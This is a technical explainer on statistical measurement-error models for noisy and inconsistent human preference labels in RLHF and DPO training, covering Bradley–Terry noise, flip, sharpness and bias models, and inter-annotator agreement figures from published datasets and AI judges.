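# Measurement-error models for noisy and inconsistent preference labels in language-model training

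## What is a preference label, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. Developers of language models collect many of these labels and use them to tune a model towards the responses that people favour, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators often disagree with one another about the same pair, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so a label is a noisy measurement of which response is better. A measurement-error model gives the annotators' errors their own parameters, which the analyst assumes or estimates alongside the quality of the responses. Many of the methods come from economics and epidemiology, where survey answers and medical records have the same problem.

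### From labels to a tuned model

The modern form of learning from comparisons comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data.

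For language models, annotators compare text responses to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an easy example in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The annotator preferred a response that names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source over one that says "Jacob Zuma". Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, part of a course on RLHF, shows two ChatGPT answers so similar that it is hard to say what a preference between them would be based on. Lambert also describes how much collection forms vary. Some allow ties, while an early Anthropic form used an eight-point scale that made annotators favor one answer. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards how strong each preference was.

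Training usually runs in three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of good responses. Next comes the reward model, often a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. The developer fits it so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. In the last stage a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses with high reward, less a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model it started from:

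maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the language model under training, π_ref is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The labels affect this objective only through the reward model r. If they make r inaccurate, the last stage optimises the wrong thing.

### The Bradley–Terry model is already a noise model

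Fitting rewards to labels requires a rule that links the two, and nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model. Write Δ for the reward gap, the reward of the first response minus that of the second. The model puts the probability that an annotator prefers the first response at

P = σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley–Terry model to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. One of the derivations in the paper applies directly to preference labels. Suppose an annotator perceives the quality of each response with an independent random error and picks whichever seems better. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this gives a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. If they follow a Gumbel distribution,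 a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many small random stimuli, it gives exactly the Bradley–Terry model. The two models usually fit data about equally well.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators sometimes pick the worse response. This choice noise shrinks as the gap between the responses grows, so an annotator picks the better response 62% of the time at a gap of 0.5 and about 98% of the time at a gap of 4. Choice noise alone can account for many "wrong" labels. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model and no other source of error, 33.6% of 300,000 labels were the opposite of the noiseless answer. Disagreement between annotators doesn't prove that either made a mistake, since two people who both follow the model will agree only 53% of the time on a pair with a gap of 0.5.

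To fit the reward model, one looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(r) = Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

summed over all comparisons, and the training loss is its negative. The loss treats easy and hard pairs very differently. If the model assigns a gap of 4 in favour of the chosen response, the comparison adds 0.018 to the loss. If the gap is 4 the other way, it adds 4.02, more than two hundred times as much. A single slip of the mouse on an obvious pair therefore weighs heavily, because under Bradley–Terry such a label should hardly ever occur.

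### What the labels can and cannot pin down

The likelihood depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. The amount added can even vary by prompt, because the annotator always compares two responses to the same prompt. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. With preference labels, the differences between rewards for the same prompt are identifiable, but the level of the rewards is not.

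The scale of the gaps comes from the noise. If annotators never erred, they would all choose the better response however small its advantage, and the labels would show only the order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this point formally, and adds that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the gaps as Bradley–Terry noise does. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 0.5 means that 62% of judgements on a pair favour the better response.

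The unit of reward therefore depends on how noisy the analyst takes annotators to be. Dividing the gap by a "temperature" T gives P = σ(Δ/T), which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses to simulate careless labellers. Doubling T has the same effect as halving every gap, so nobody can tell the two apart from labels alone. Either change reduces the rate of correct labels for a pair from 90% to 75%. The Bradley–Terry model removes this ambiguity by fixing T at 1. The ambiguity returns when a model also has to learn the amount of noise, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves it by adding information about individual responses that comparisons cannot supply.

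The scale of the rewards affects the last stage of training. In the known solution to the penalised objective, the tuned model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Halving all the rewards without changing β therefore keeps the tuned model closer to where it started, just as doubling the penalty weight β would. A noise model that rescales the rewards also changes the tuned model, unless the developer adjusts β to match.

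### DPO, the route without a reward model

The same solution makes it possible to skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned it round to express the reward in terms of the tuned model:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising constant that would be very expensive to compute. It depends only on the prompt, however, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the rewards of two responses. What remains is the margin, the reward gap that the model being trained assigns in favour of the response labelled better:

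m = β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, minimises the average of −log σ(m) over the labelled pairs. A response's reward is β times the increase in its log-probability since training began. DPO trains the language model directly with this classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry model and its assumption about noise. Rafailov and his co-authors show that DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m), so the pairs with the most weight are those where the model ranks the responses against the label. These pairs teach the model the most if their labels are right, but they also push it hardest in the wrong direction if their labels are reversed.

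### Three departures from Bradley–Terry

Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true one. Epidemiologists distinguish random error, which comes from chance, from systematic error, which tends in one direction (*Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*). In the textbook case, called "classical" error, readings are right on average. A yes-or-no record cannot have classical error. Meyer and Mittag (2014) point out in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* that if the true answer is yes, the record can only err towards no, so the error always depends on the truth and biases the estimates.

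If a "wrong" preference label is one that favors the response with the lower reward, some labels will be wrong under the Bradley–Terry model, and the fitting procedure already allows for them. Only errors that shift a label's probability away from σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap, need a separate model. These errors take at least three forms.

The simplest is the flip. An annotator reaches a Bradley–Terry judgement, and then a misclick or a misread instruction reverses the record with probability ε, the flip rate, whatever the reward gap. The first response gets the label if the judgement favoured it and no flip occurred, or if the judgement went against it and a flip did occur. Adding the two cases gives

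P = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

The probability of a correct label never rises above 1 − ε, however large the gap. This limit matters most for easy pairs. With ε = 0.1, the share of wrong labels rises from about 2% to 11% at a gap of 4, but only from 38% to 40% at a gap of 0.5, because flips do little harm when the label is already close to a coin toss. The factor 1 − 2ε is a special case of a result that Meyer and Mittag take from earlier econometric work, in which misclassification shrinks the measured effect of any variable by a factor of one minus the sum of the two error probabilities.

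Christiano et al. included such a term in 2017, because people keep making mistakes at some constant rate even when the difference in reward is extreme. They assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, which amounts to ε = 0.05 because half of all random answers are right. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain the choice of 10%, and estimates the figure from data instead. Experimenters also usually flip labels when they want to test a method. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of pairs as the standard protocol. The nominal noise level in these tests understates the real one, because the original labels also contain errors. If 10% of the pairs in a dataset were already the wrong way round, swapping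 20% at random leaves 26% wrong.

Annotators can also differ in how sharply they tell good responses from bad. Let annotator j have a sharpness s_j:

P = σ(s_jΔ)

When s_j = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, and when s_j = 0 the annotator is guessing. An annotator with a sharpness of 0.5 labels every pair as if the gap were half as large, which lowers the share of correct labels from 98% to 88% at a gap of 4 and from 62% to 56% at a gap of 0.5. Compared with flipping 10% of labels, this reduces accuracy more on the hard pair and about the same on the easy one. On a very easy pair, with a gap of 8, the annotator with a sharpness of 0.5 is still right 98% of the time, while one who flips 10% of labels is right only 90% of the time. An analyst who wants to know which kind of error a dataset contains should therefore include some comparisons with obvious answers.

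The problem of scale also affects sharpness. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward weights and the choice temperature by the same number doesn't change any choice probability, and removes the ambiguity by making the weights sum to one. With several annotators, one can fix the average sharpness and estimate which annotators are above or below it. Liu and his co-authors object that one number per person may not be enough, since the same annotator can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others.

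Bias, the last of the three, adds a constant push:

P = σ(Δ + b)

A positive b favours the first response, perhaps only because it came first. Bias does the most harm on hard pairs, where the gap is small. Suppose b = 1 and the better response is in second place. An annotator chooses the better response 95% of the time at a gap of 4, but only 38% of the time at a gap of 0.5. At the smaller gap most annotators choose the worse response, so asking more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain. Flips at a rate below one half and low sharpness can shrink the majority for the better response, but they can't reverse it.

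| Probability of a correct label | Hard pair (gap 0.5) | Easy pair (gap 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry alone | 62% | 98% |
| Flip rate ε = 0.1 | 60% | 89% |
| Sharpness s = 0.5 | 56% | 88% |
| Bias of 1 against the better response | 38% | 95% |
| Bias of 1 towards the better response | 82% | 99% |

A developer can turn a bias towards the first response into extra random noise by shuffling the order. Shuffling does not work for length, because length is a property of the response itself. If annotators favour longer responses in proportion to the extra words, b changes from pair to pair, and a reward function with a built-in bonus for length will reproduce every label probability perfectly. The labels alone cannot separate the bonus from real quality. The same is true of a confident tone, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says labellers may reward even when the answer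 is wrong. Biases of this sort seem the most worrying of the three, because the data will show no sign of a poor fit.

Real judgements break the Bradley–Terry assumptions in other ways. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, mention cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because they judge each pair on a different quality. Some disagreement reflects differing values and is not error.

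Adding an error term to the model may not help. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that an analyst who knows enough about the error can undo the bias it causes, but that the corrected estimate is more variable. Meyer and Mittag had both survey answers about food stamps and the administrative records, so they could check corrections against the truth. A good model of the misreporting served as a substitute for accurate data, but a bad one gave worse results than ignoring the misreporting. Preference labels seldom come with a comparable record to check against. How do the estimated rewards and their error bars change when ε, s_j or b is added to the model?

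## How often do annotators agree about which response is better?

Most evidence of how noisy preference labels are comes from giving the same pair of responses to two people and counting how often they pick the same one. Developers mostly report agreement rates between 60% and 80%, while random choices would agree 50% of the time. Similar rates can describe very different data, because each team decides whose labels to compare, how to handle ties and which pairs to leave out.

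### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it flatters annotators when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose annotators A and B both judge 100 pairs, each with one response from a new model and one from an old model:

| | B prefers new | B prefers old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
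| A prefers new | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| A prefers old | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 pairs. But each of them prefers the new model 90% of the time, and two people who picked it at that rate without reading anything would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement, p_e, from the observed agreement, p_o, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

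κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) = (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.11

So the same labels give an agreement rate of 84% but a kappa close to zero. A and B agree that the new model is usually better, but they hardly agree on which cases are exceptions.

Kappa also depends on how the analyst codes the labels. Suppose the analyst records "first" or "second" instead of "new" or "old", and the new model's response comes first in half the pairs in every cell of the table. Each annotator then picks "first" 50 times, chance agreement falls to 50%, and kappa rises to (0.84 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.68, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. When each annotator chooses the two options equally often, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46.

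Many collection forms also ask how much better the preferred response is. On a scale from −2 (the second response is much better) to 2 (the first is much better), ordinary kappa treats "slightly better" against "much better" as a complete disagreement. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each disagreement by its squared distance, so neighbouring answers cost 1 and answers at opposite ends cost 16:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared difference observed)/(average squared difference expected by chance)

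With only two options this equals Cohen's kappa. On a longer scale, a few head-on conflicts can outweigh many small differences.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between labels. It estimates chance disagreement from the pooled labels of all annotators, so it can handle any number of annotators and pairs that some of them skipped. In the example, 180 of the 200 labels favour the new model. Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ 18.1% of the time, while A and B differed on 16% of pairs, so alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.181 = 0.12.

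In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, two annotators judged 23 pairs and agreed on 78.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.658 and an alpha of 0.663. The agreement rate and kappa imply chance agreement of about 37%, which suggests that there were more than two possible answers. With two equally common answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 78.3% would have given a kappa of only 0.57.

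### The reported figures

Most early figures come from OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators picked the best of four samples, so random choices would match 25% of the time. Two hired annotators chose the same summary 46% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 61% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairs of summaries and a nine-point scale instead. Its annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers 73% (±4 points). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced its training data, who ranked four to nine responses at a time.

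Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports agreement of about 63%, which it calls poor. That figure measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers themselves. The two companies also wanted different things from their annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that Anthropic chose workers for the sophistication of their conversations with the model, and hoped that varied data from many people would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

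*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system that simulates human feedback with language models, reports that one crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. Agreement with just one other crowdworker would probably have been lower, because a majority label is less noisy than one person's label. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

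In several projects from 2023 and 2024, agreement varied with the question annotators were asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains separate models for helpfulness and harm, found higher agreement when crowdworkers judged the two qualities separately than when they gave one overall verdict. Students who labelled data for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, agreed more often about harmlessness than about helpfulness. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, agreement ranged from 60% to 74% across eleven kinds of task. Yan, Lou and colleagues at the Chinese company Baichuan compared trained in-house experts with annotators hired from the public on 209 pairs in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024).

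More recent work uses weighted kappa more often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had released only combined labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had computer-science students relabel 720 instances from Anthropic's dataset. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, tested human and AI annotators on 300 pairs of Chinese responses.

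| Year | Source | Who labelled | Labels and ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Freelancers; researchers | Best of four | Summaries: 46%; 61% |
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Trained contractors | Usually one label per pair, some shared pairs; nine-point scale | 72% |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened contractors; unscreened contractors | Rankings of four to nine responses | 72.6%; 77.3% |
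| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowdworkers against researchers | Choice between two | About 63% |
| 2023 | *AlpacaFarm* | One crowdworker against a majority of three | Forced choice, no ties | 66% |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers | Separate verdicts; one overall verdict | Helpfulness 69.0%, safety 66.5%; overall 61.7% |
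| 2024 | *RMB* | Students | Separate verdicts | Helpfulness 70%, harmlessness 86% |
| 2024 | *HREF* | Screened annotators, each against the others | Four labels per pair | 67.0% |
| 2024 | Yan and colleagues | Experts against public hires | Better, same or worse | 70% the same, 4.5% opposite |
| 2025 | MultiPref, in Zhang and colleagues | 189 online workers | Four labels per pair; ties allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
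| 2025 | HelpSteer2, in Zhang and colleagues | About 1,000 crowdworkers | Three to five people score each response from 1 to 5; equal scores make a tie | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| 2025 | Dsouza and Kovatchev | 33 students | Two labels per pair; ties allowed | 59%; weighted kappa 0.40 |
| 2025 | Jin and colleagues | Three PhD students | Three labels per pair; ties allowed | 77% to 80% |
| 2026 | *RideWay* | Two annotators | Two labels per pair | 78.3%; kappa 0.658 |

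### Why the figures are hard to compare

An agreement rate can look low simply because annotators had more options to choose from. Two researchers who agree on the best of four samples 61% of the time have about the same kappa as two people who agree on 74% of pairs.

How ties are counted affects the agreement rate even more. In the data that Dsouza and Kovatchev collected, two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs if "no preference" counts as a separate answer. The rate rises to 81% if a tie counts as compatible with any answer, since the students preferred opposite responses on only the other 19%. Excluding pairs on which just one student saw a tie would give 59/(59 + 19), or 76%.

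The Baichuan test can produce an even wider range of agreement rates, from 70% to 92%, depending on how ties are treated. Experts and public hires gave the same verdict on 70% of the 209 pairs, with ties included. When Yan and colleagues counted only "better" and "worse" verdicts, 77% matched and 6.5% were opposite. The remaining 16% or so are presumably pairs on which one group saw a difference and the other called a tie. Excluding those pairs would raise agreement to 77/(77 + 6.5), or 92%. When *Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared its annotators with the researchers, it excluded pairs on which either side was indifferent. AlpacaFarm allowed no ties, so people who saw no difference had to guess, and two guesses match half the time.

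Filtering also raises agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs on which two students were three or four points apart on a five-point scale, about 13% of the total. Agreement on the preferred response rose from 59% to 67%, and kappa from 0.40 to 0.64. Removing the largest disagreements raises agreement among the remaining pairs even if their labels are no more accurate than before, though Dsouza and Kovatchev take the increase as a sign of a high-quality dataset. The public release of HelpSteer2 also leaves out samples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues put them back before computing their 0.389, so the released data should give a higher figure.

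Teams also select annotators, often for agreeing with the team. AlpacaFarm's developers kept the 16 of 34 applicants who matched the developers' own labels more than 70% of the time. OpenAI's summarization team kept annotators who passed a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers. It then gave them feedback, ran a shared chat room for hard cases and dismissed the weakest performers. Such training can remove careless mistakes, but it can also teach everyone the same conventions, which raises agreement whether or not the conventions are good. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed comparisons with each other, but their judgements were then no longer independent.

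Screening annotators doesn't always increase agreement. OpenAI selected one group of InstructGPT contractors partly for agreement, a practice that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* contrasts with Anthropic's. The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the unscreened group.

Agreement may depend as much on how close the two responses are in quality as on who judges them. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries were sampled from the same model with a lot of randomness, and about 80% of the time when one was such a sample and the other was a human-written reference. The Bradley–Terry model would predict a difference like this even if people were equally careful in both cases. If every pair had the same reward gap and choice noise were the only source of error, a gap of about 1.2 would give 65% agreement and a gap of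 about 2.1 would give 80%. Large gaps may also help explain the high agreement among the students in TaP. The responses came from 65 models of very different sizes, and the selection procedure favoured variety, so many pairs were probably easy to judge.

HelpSteer2's annotators agreed more than MultiPref's by weighted kappa, but that statistic doesn't show how often annotators strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues also counted the pairs on which annotators preferred opposite responses. Not counting disagreements where everyone had at most a slight preference, these made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, consistent with the kappas. But annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 15% of pairs in HelpSteer2, compared with 11% in MultiPref. The collection methods may explain some of this, since MultiPref's annotators compared the responses directly, while HelpSteer2's scored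 each response and Zhang and colleagues subtracted the scores. They attribute most of the disagreement in both datasets to taste and unclear prompts, and a smaller part to annotator error.

### When the same person judges twice

Two people may disagree because each has a stable view and the views differ, or because both are unsure and would answer differently another day. Repeated judgements from the same annotator help to separate these explanations. Dsouza and Kovatchev collected something close to repeated judgements by having each student compare pairs of responses and, in a separate session with the items reshuffled, rate the same responses one at a time from 1 to 5.

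The preference implied by a student's ratings matched the same student's direct comparison on 60% of pairs. Direct comparisons by two different students matched on 59%. The difference is clearer when ties count as compatible. Students then reversed their own preference on 12% of pairs, while two different students held opposite preferences on 19%. The corresponding kappas are 0.50 and 0.40.

The change of format makes this an imperfect test, because someone can give two responses the same rating and still prefer one of them. Students would probably have been more consistent if they had answered exactly the same question again. Even so, the small gap between 12% and 19% suggests that a good part of the apparent disagreement between people also occurs within individuals. A model that gives each annotator fixed preferences and no random error would miss this inconsistency.

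### Agreement among AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and these AI judges agree with each other more than people do. In TaP, six models agreed with one another on 90% to 96% of pairs, while the three students did so on 77% to 80%. Agreement between a student and a model ranged from 74% to 90%. Two of the students agreed with every AI judge more often than with either fellow student, as one would expect if the judges had less random error than people. Jin and colleagues also gave the judges an advantage by showing them each pair in both orders and averaging the scores, which reduces any preference for a response based on its position.

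High agreement among judges doesn't establish that they are accurate. Two judges that always pick the longer response will agree 100% of the time, however often the longer response is worse. Agreement falls when annotators make independent errors, but an error they all share leaves it unchanged or even raises it. Human annotators have the same problem. On a hard pair with a reward gap of 0.5, a bias of 1 against the better response cuts the share of correct labels from 62% to 38%, but two annotators who both have this bias agree as often as they would without it.

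AlpacaFarm measured how often a new label differed from the majority of three earlier ones. The rate was 35% for people, who differ from one another as well as from themselves, and 10% for a single GPT-4 judge. Yet the best GPT-4 prompt matched the human majority only 68% of the time, barely more than the 66% for a person. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from noise in the three-person majority, which even a perfect judge would sometimes contradict. But GPT-4's greater consistency clearly brought it little closer to what people preferred.

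Dsouza and Kovatchev found a sharper contrast with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They counted the response that was less surprising under a model's predictions as the one it preferred. Most pairs of models had weighted kappas above 0.8, but each model agreed with people less than people agreed among themselves. Several pairs consisted of a model and its fine-tuned version, which have most of their training in common, so shared errors are easy to explain. Because the models were small and the method indirect, the result is weak evidence about stronger judges that receive explicit instructions.

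Measured agreement between AI judges and people depends on which pairs are tested. Yan and colleagues report a test of a judge based mainly on GPT-4, using 85 pairs picked mainly from cases on which two human groups, experts and public hires, had disagreed. The judge agreed with the experts 64% of the time and with the public hires 44% of the time. Yan and colleagues describe the 64% as a drop from the 70% agreement between the two human groups, but given how the pairs were picked, the result arguably speaks in the judge's favour. RMB scored AI judges only on pairs where all three human annotators had agreed, and the judges matched them between 76% and 98% of the time, depending on the method and the quality being judged. HREF did not restrict its pairs in either way, and its best AI method and its human annotators both scored about 67%.

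AlpacaFarm also tested whether a more consistent judge gives better training data. Its developers trained one model on labels from the single GPT-4 judge and another on labels from a deliberately noisy group of simulated annotators. Human evaluators preferred the first model to a fixed reference model 50% of the time, and the second 43% of the time. A model trained on human labels reached 55%, even though those labels were far less consistent than GPT-4's. The comparison favours human labels somewhat, because humans also evaluated the models.

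## What do one, two or three labels per comparison reveal about error rates?

A noise model depends on how often each annotator is wrong, which a developer can estimate from an agreement rate only by making extra assumptions. The fewer labels the developer collects per pair, the stronger those assumptions must be.

### Two labels

Suppose each pair has a correct answer, the latent label, and each annotator finds it with probability a. If two annotators make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

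agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 73%, about what OpenAI's early projects reported, then implies an accuracy of 84%. Annotators are more accurate than their agreement rate because a mistake by either one can produce a disagreement. The usual range of 60% to 80% agreement corresponds to accuracies between 72% and 89%.

The formula assumes that both annotators are equally good. If they have accuracies a₁ and a₂, it becomes

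2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1),

which is one equation with two unknowns. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. If the researchers never erred, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. If the two groups were equally accurate, both were right about 76% of the time.

A more serious problem is that choice noise alone can produce the same disagreement. At a reward gap of 1.65, a careful annotator prefers the better response with probability 0.84, so two of them will agree on 73% of such pairs. At least three quite different datasets would produce the same agreement rate:

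| Reward gaps | Flip rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Very large on every pair | 16% | 73% |
| 1.65 on every pair | 0 | 73% |
| 4 on half the pairs, 0 on the other half | 0 | 73% |

More labels per pair would distinguish the third dataset from the other two, because its votes would split evenly on half the pairs and hardly at all on the rest. No number of labels would distinguish the other two from each other, because in both, each label favours the better response with probability 0.84.

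If the gaps really are 1.65, the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the reward model should learn a gap of 1.65. An analyst who attributes the same disagreement to a 16% flip rate will instead conclude that the gaps are infinite. Analysts can tell the two explanations apart by checking pairs known from other evidence to have a large gap, where flips persist but choice noise does not.

### Three labels

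Once there are three annotators, a developer can estimate each one's accuracy separately without knowing any of the right answers. Let a label be +1 if it favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second. The product of two annotators' labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't, so its average is twice the agreement rate minus one. If the annotators err independently given the latent label, and err equally often whichever response is better, this average equals (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1), where a_i and a_j are the two annotators' accuracies. If the first response is also the better one half the time, which a developer can arrange by shuffling the order, the average is the correlation between the two annotators' labels, r_ij.

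Three annotators have three such correlations, which is enough to solve for three accuracies. Multiplying the two correlations that involve annotator 1 and dividing by the third leaves only annotator 1's accuracy:

(2a₁ − 1)² = r₁₂ · r₁₃ / r₂₃

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The correlations are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24.

- Annotator 1: √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, so the accuracy is 0.9.
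- Annotator 2: √(0.48 × 0.24/0.32) = 0.6, so the accuracy is 0.8.
- Annotator 3: √(0.32 × 0.24/0.48) = 0.4, so the accuracy is 0.7.

The division makes these estimates fragile in small samples. With 100 shared pairs, the 62% agreement rate between annotators 2 and 3 has a standard error of about five percentage points. If they agreed on 57% of pairs, the formula would give an accuracy of 102% for annotator 1. With 1,000 pairs, an agreement rate one standard error too low would raise the estimate from 90% to a tolerable 93%. For larger groups, or for annotators who err more in one direction, analysts usually fit the Dawid–Skene model, which gives each annotator a confusion matrix.

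The square root also has two solutions. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce exactly the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because three people who are usually wrong about the same pairs agree as often as three who are usually right. Two-way labels can't distinguish these solutions without the assumption that annotators do better than chance. Assuming this of one annotator is enough, because the signs of the correlations then show whether each of the others does better or worse than chance.

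*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that the assumption is unnecessary when there are three or more possible answers. The paper studies language models that answer questions, and assumes that each model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. Three models with independent errors are then enough, provided none of them has exactly the accuracy of random guessing. When there are only two options, a model that rarely gives the right answer always makes the same mistake, but with three its mistakes are split between two wrong answers, so its pattern of agreement differs from that of a model that is usually right.

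Preference labels lack this benefit when annotators must pick one of two responses. Allowing ties adds a third answer, but mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly between the two wrong answers. When one response is clearly better, an annotator who misjudges the pair will probably call it a tie more often than choose the worse response.

The idea seems to work in practice where questions have right answers. Rozza and colleagues combined nine small models on a benchmark of 1,560 questions, using weights inferred from agreement alone. The combination got 76.9% right, and weights fitted to the correct answers gave no statistically significant improvement.

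### When errors are correlated

All of this assumes independent errors, but annotators of preference data have many reasons to make the same mistakes. Suppose three annotators are each right 70% of the time. The first two both tend to favor long responses, and they agree with each other on 80% of pairs. The third errs independently and agrees with each of them on 58%. The formula gives an estimated accuracy of 89% for each of the first two and 60% for the third. A developer who weighted the annotators by these estimates would rely mostly on the two who share a bias. If all three made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on every pair, and the formula would give each an estimated accuracy of 100%.

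Errors are also correlated when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose three careful annotators label the third dataset from the table above, but the gap on the hard half is tiny instead of zero, so every pair still has a better response. Each annotator picks the better response on about 74% of all pairs. The formula gives 84%, because agreement on the easy half counts as evidence of skill on every pair. Reward gaps surely vary in any real preference dataset, so I expect accuracies computed this way to be too high even when nobody is biased.

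A fourth annotator allows a partial check of whether errors are independent. If they are, the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ should all be equal, and a bias shared by two annotators will usually make them unequal. This check can miss variation in difficulty between comparisons, which may raise all six correlations by the same factor. However, that variation also makes all four annotators agree more often than the pairwise correlations would predict.

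### One label

Most preference data has one label per pair, so there is no agreement to measure. Three papers with a common co-author, Xiaocheng Li of Imperial College London, propose ways to assess annotators in this situation. They share a simple model of carelessness, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *How Humans Help LLMs*. With probability η, the annotator attends to the pair and prefers the first response with probability p, the share of the population who would prefer it. Otherwise the annotator tosses a coin:

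P = ½ + η(p − ½)

This is the flip model in different notation, with a flip rate of (1 − η)/2. Christiano and his co-authors assumed in 2017 that 10% of answers were random, which corresponds to η = 0.9.

One label per pair does not identify η unless the analyst knows something about p. An annotator who favours the first response with probability 0.84 may be fully attentive to a pair on which 84% of people favour that response. The annotator may also be attentive only 68% of the time, choosing at random otherwise, on a pair where everyone favours it. A reward model trained on all the labels can supply an estimate of p, but its errors are then hard to separate from the annotators'.

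The three papers instead use comparisons for which the analyst can predict, at least on average, what an attentive annotator would do. Each comparison is a check that the annotator passes with probability (1 + kη)/2, where k is 1 if an attentive annotator always passes and 0 if even an attentive annotator passes only by chance. The table, calculated from these probabilities, shows roughly how many checks it takes to tell an annotator who is always attentive from one who guesses on 20% of pairs, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

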